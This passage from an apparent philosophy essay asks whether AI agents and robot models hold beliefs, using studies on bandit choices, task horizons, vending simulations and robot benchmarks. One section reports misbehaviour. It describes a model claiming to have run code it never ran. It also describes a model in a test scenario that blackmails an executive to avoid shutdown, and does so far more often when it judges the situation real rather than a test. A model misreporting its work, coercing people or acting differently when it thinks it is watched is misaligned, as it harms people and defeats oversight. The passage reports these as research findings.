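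The agent's notes can also conflict with what it does. Suppose somebody renames config.yaml overnight. The next day the agent lists the folder, sees the new name and opens the right file, though its note still gives the old name. We would say that it now believes the file has a new name. So a belief can't simply be a sentence in the notes, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would do better to attribute it to the assembly. This is easy for an interpretationist, because the assembly is what acts, but harder for a representationalist, because the state with the right role may sometimes be in the notes and sometimes in the model's activations.

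### When saying and doing come apart

If an agent says one thing and does another, an interpreter has to decide which shows what it believes. Thomas Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied such a case with Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. The model played a game with ten options that paid out differently, like a row of slot machines. The researchers told it to use a standard rule, which is to add a bonus to the average payout of rarely tried options and then choose the option with the highest total.

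The largest version of Gemma 2, with 27 billion weights, wrote out the reasoning correctly 87 per cent of the time. Even when its reasoning was correct, it picked the option with the best payout so far 58 per cent of the time, and the option the rule selected only 21 per cent of the time. The model could work out which option the rule selected, but the result had little effect on its choice. Further training on the rewards narrowed the gap. People also act against their better judgement, but we would doubt that someone who did so most of the time meant what she said. Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

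A model can also describe actions it never took. In 2025 the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 frequently wrote that it had run code when it had no tool for running any. An agent's harness logs every command, so anyone can check such a claim against the log.

In other experiments, a model's statements do predict its actions. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The researchers also asked the model to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test.

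We would expect this if the written judgement expressed a belief that affected the decision. However, the researchers didn't choose which judgement the model would write, so something else in those runs may have led to both the judgement and the blackmail. A better test would replace one written judgement with the other and check whether the action changes.

### How long agents keep going

The research organisation METR estimates the length of task that an agent can complete half of the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) put this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For GPT-4, from 2023, it was about three and a half minutes, according to figures METR published in January 2026.

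METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The hours measure how long a person would need for a task, not how long the agent runs, and the agent fails half of the time on tasks of that length. Most of the tasks involve software and have a clear result that a program can score, unlike much ordinary work.

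An agent can hardly finish a day's programming without keeping track of what it has done, noticing failed steps and returning to its goal. The measurements are therefore good evidence that information can keep guiding an agent's actions for a long time, but not that the agent cares about the result, because a system could persist just as well by working through a list.

Agents can also persist in a mistake. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models from early 2025 or before run a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. All the models had some runs that went wrong, for instance because they misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and they rarely recovered. The failures didn't coincide with the model's prompt filling up, so a simple lack of room doesn't explain them. An agent that tries to stock its machine with goods that are still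 on a lorry makes a mistake very like the dog's about the oak, though the dog would eventually look elsewhere.

### Robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and turns them into robot movements. Developers usually start with a multimodal model and train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represents a robot's movements as tokens, as it does words. At each step the model writes whole numbers from 0 to 255 that set how far the robot's hand moves in three directions, how far it turns about three axes and how wide it opens. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres back or forward in one step, each number for that direction covers a slice of 10 ÷ 256, or about 0.04 centimetres, and 192 means about 2.5 centimetres forward. The robot moves, the camera takes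 another picture, and the model writes the next set of numbers. Some newer models, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, produce short bursts of continuous movement, which suits tasks like folding a shirt.

Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its model π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model first generates a short instruction in text, such as to pick up a plate, and then produces the movements to carry it out. After training on data from about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a version trained on the test homes themselves. This suggests that it had learned something about plates and sinks in general, though the developers chose the tasks and did the testing.

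Independent tests have gone less well. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried a version of π0 in their own laboratory in 2025, without training it further. In more than 300 trials, it got a little over 40 per cent of the way through its tasks on average. It often moved sensibly towards the right object but then failed to finish the task.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues, raises a more serious doubt about belief. It examines models that succeed over 90 per cent of the time on a well-known set of simulated tasks. When Zhou and colleagues changed details such as the objects, their positions and the instructions, success rates fell to as low as zero. Some models made the same grasping movements even when an irrelevant object had replaced the target or the instruction was gibberish.

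A robot that reaches for a bowl in this way doesn't take the bowl to be there, because it would move the same way if the bowl were gone. It resembles the wasp whose elaborate nest-stocking fails after a small disturbance. However, these models had extra training on a narrow set of nearly identical scenes, which encourages memorisation. A model that copes with an unfamiliar kitchen can't be relying on memorised positions alone. If a robot's movements depend on what its camera shows, it can do what Shanahan asked for and go and see whether there is water in the pot.

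### What an animal still has

A user or developer normally sets an agent's goal, but that alone doesn't distinguish it from an animal, since a jay didn't choose to like worms. It also matters little that the goal came from someone else's instruction, since a guide dog that leads its owner round a hole is doing a task people taught it. But the dog also wants food, rest and company, and goes after them without a command. When a coding agent finishes its task, the harness stops calling the model and the system pursues nothing until the next request. This difference matters only on the strict version of the action criterion.

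An agent also has nothing to lose if it is wrong. A jay that misjudges its worms may go hungry, but when an agent makes a bad edit, the user suffers. Ma and Narayanan discuss theories that base intelligence on the need to stay alive, and reply that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal, which a sufficiently demanding digital goal could replace. Their reply seems right about belief too, since a man who no longer cares whether he lives can still believe that a bus is coming. But an animal's needs give us a reason, independent of anything it was trained to do, to think that it wants things. Because an agent gives us no such reason, it is doubtful whether it meets the strict version, though having nothing at stake doesn't prove that it fails.

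Animals also learn more from their actions than a coding agent does, since the agent has only its notes to learn from. Physical Intelligence narrowed this gap in 2025 with π\*0.6, a robot model that improved at jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry through practice and human correction. On some of the hardest tasks, the training more than doubled how much the robot got done in a given time and roughly halved its failures. But the developers collected the attempts and retrained the model on them, so the robot still couldn't learn by itself as it worked, the way a jay can.

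Lasting learning matters most to someone who thinks that belief requires a history of action. A chatbot trained on human ratings met this requirement only weakly. An agent trained on whole tasks has a much better claim to meeting it, because the agent sees the result of each command and must use it to earn its reward. The requirement doesn't obviously mean that the weights must keep changing after training. People with severe amnesia can no longer form lasting memories of what they do, but they still have beliefs, including new ones about what is in front of them.
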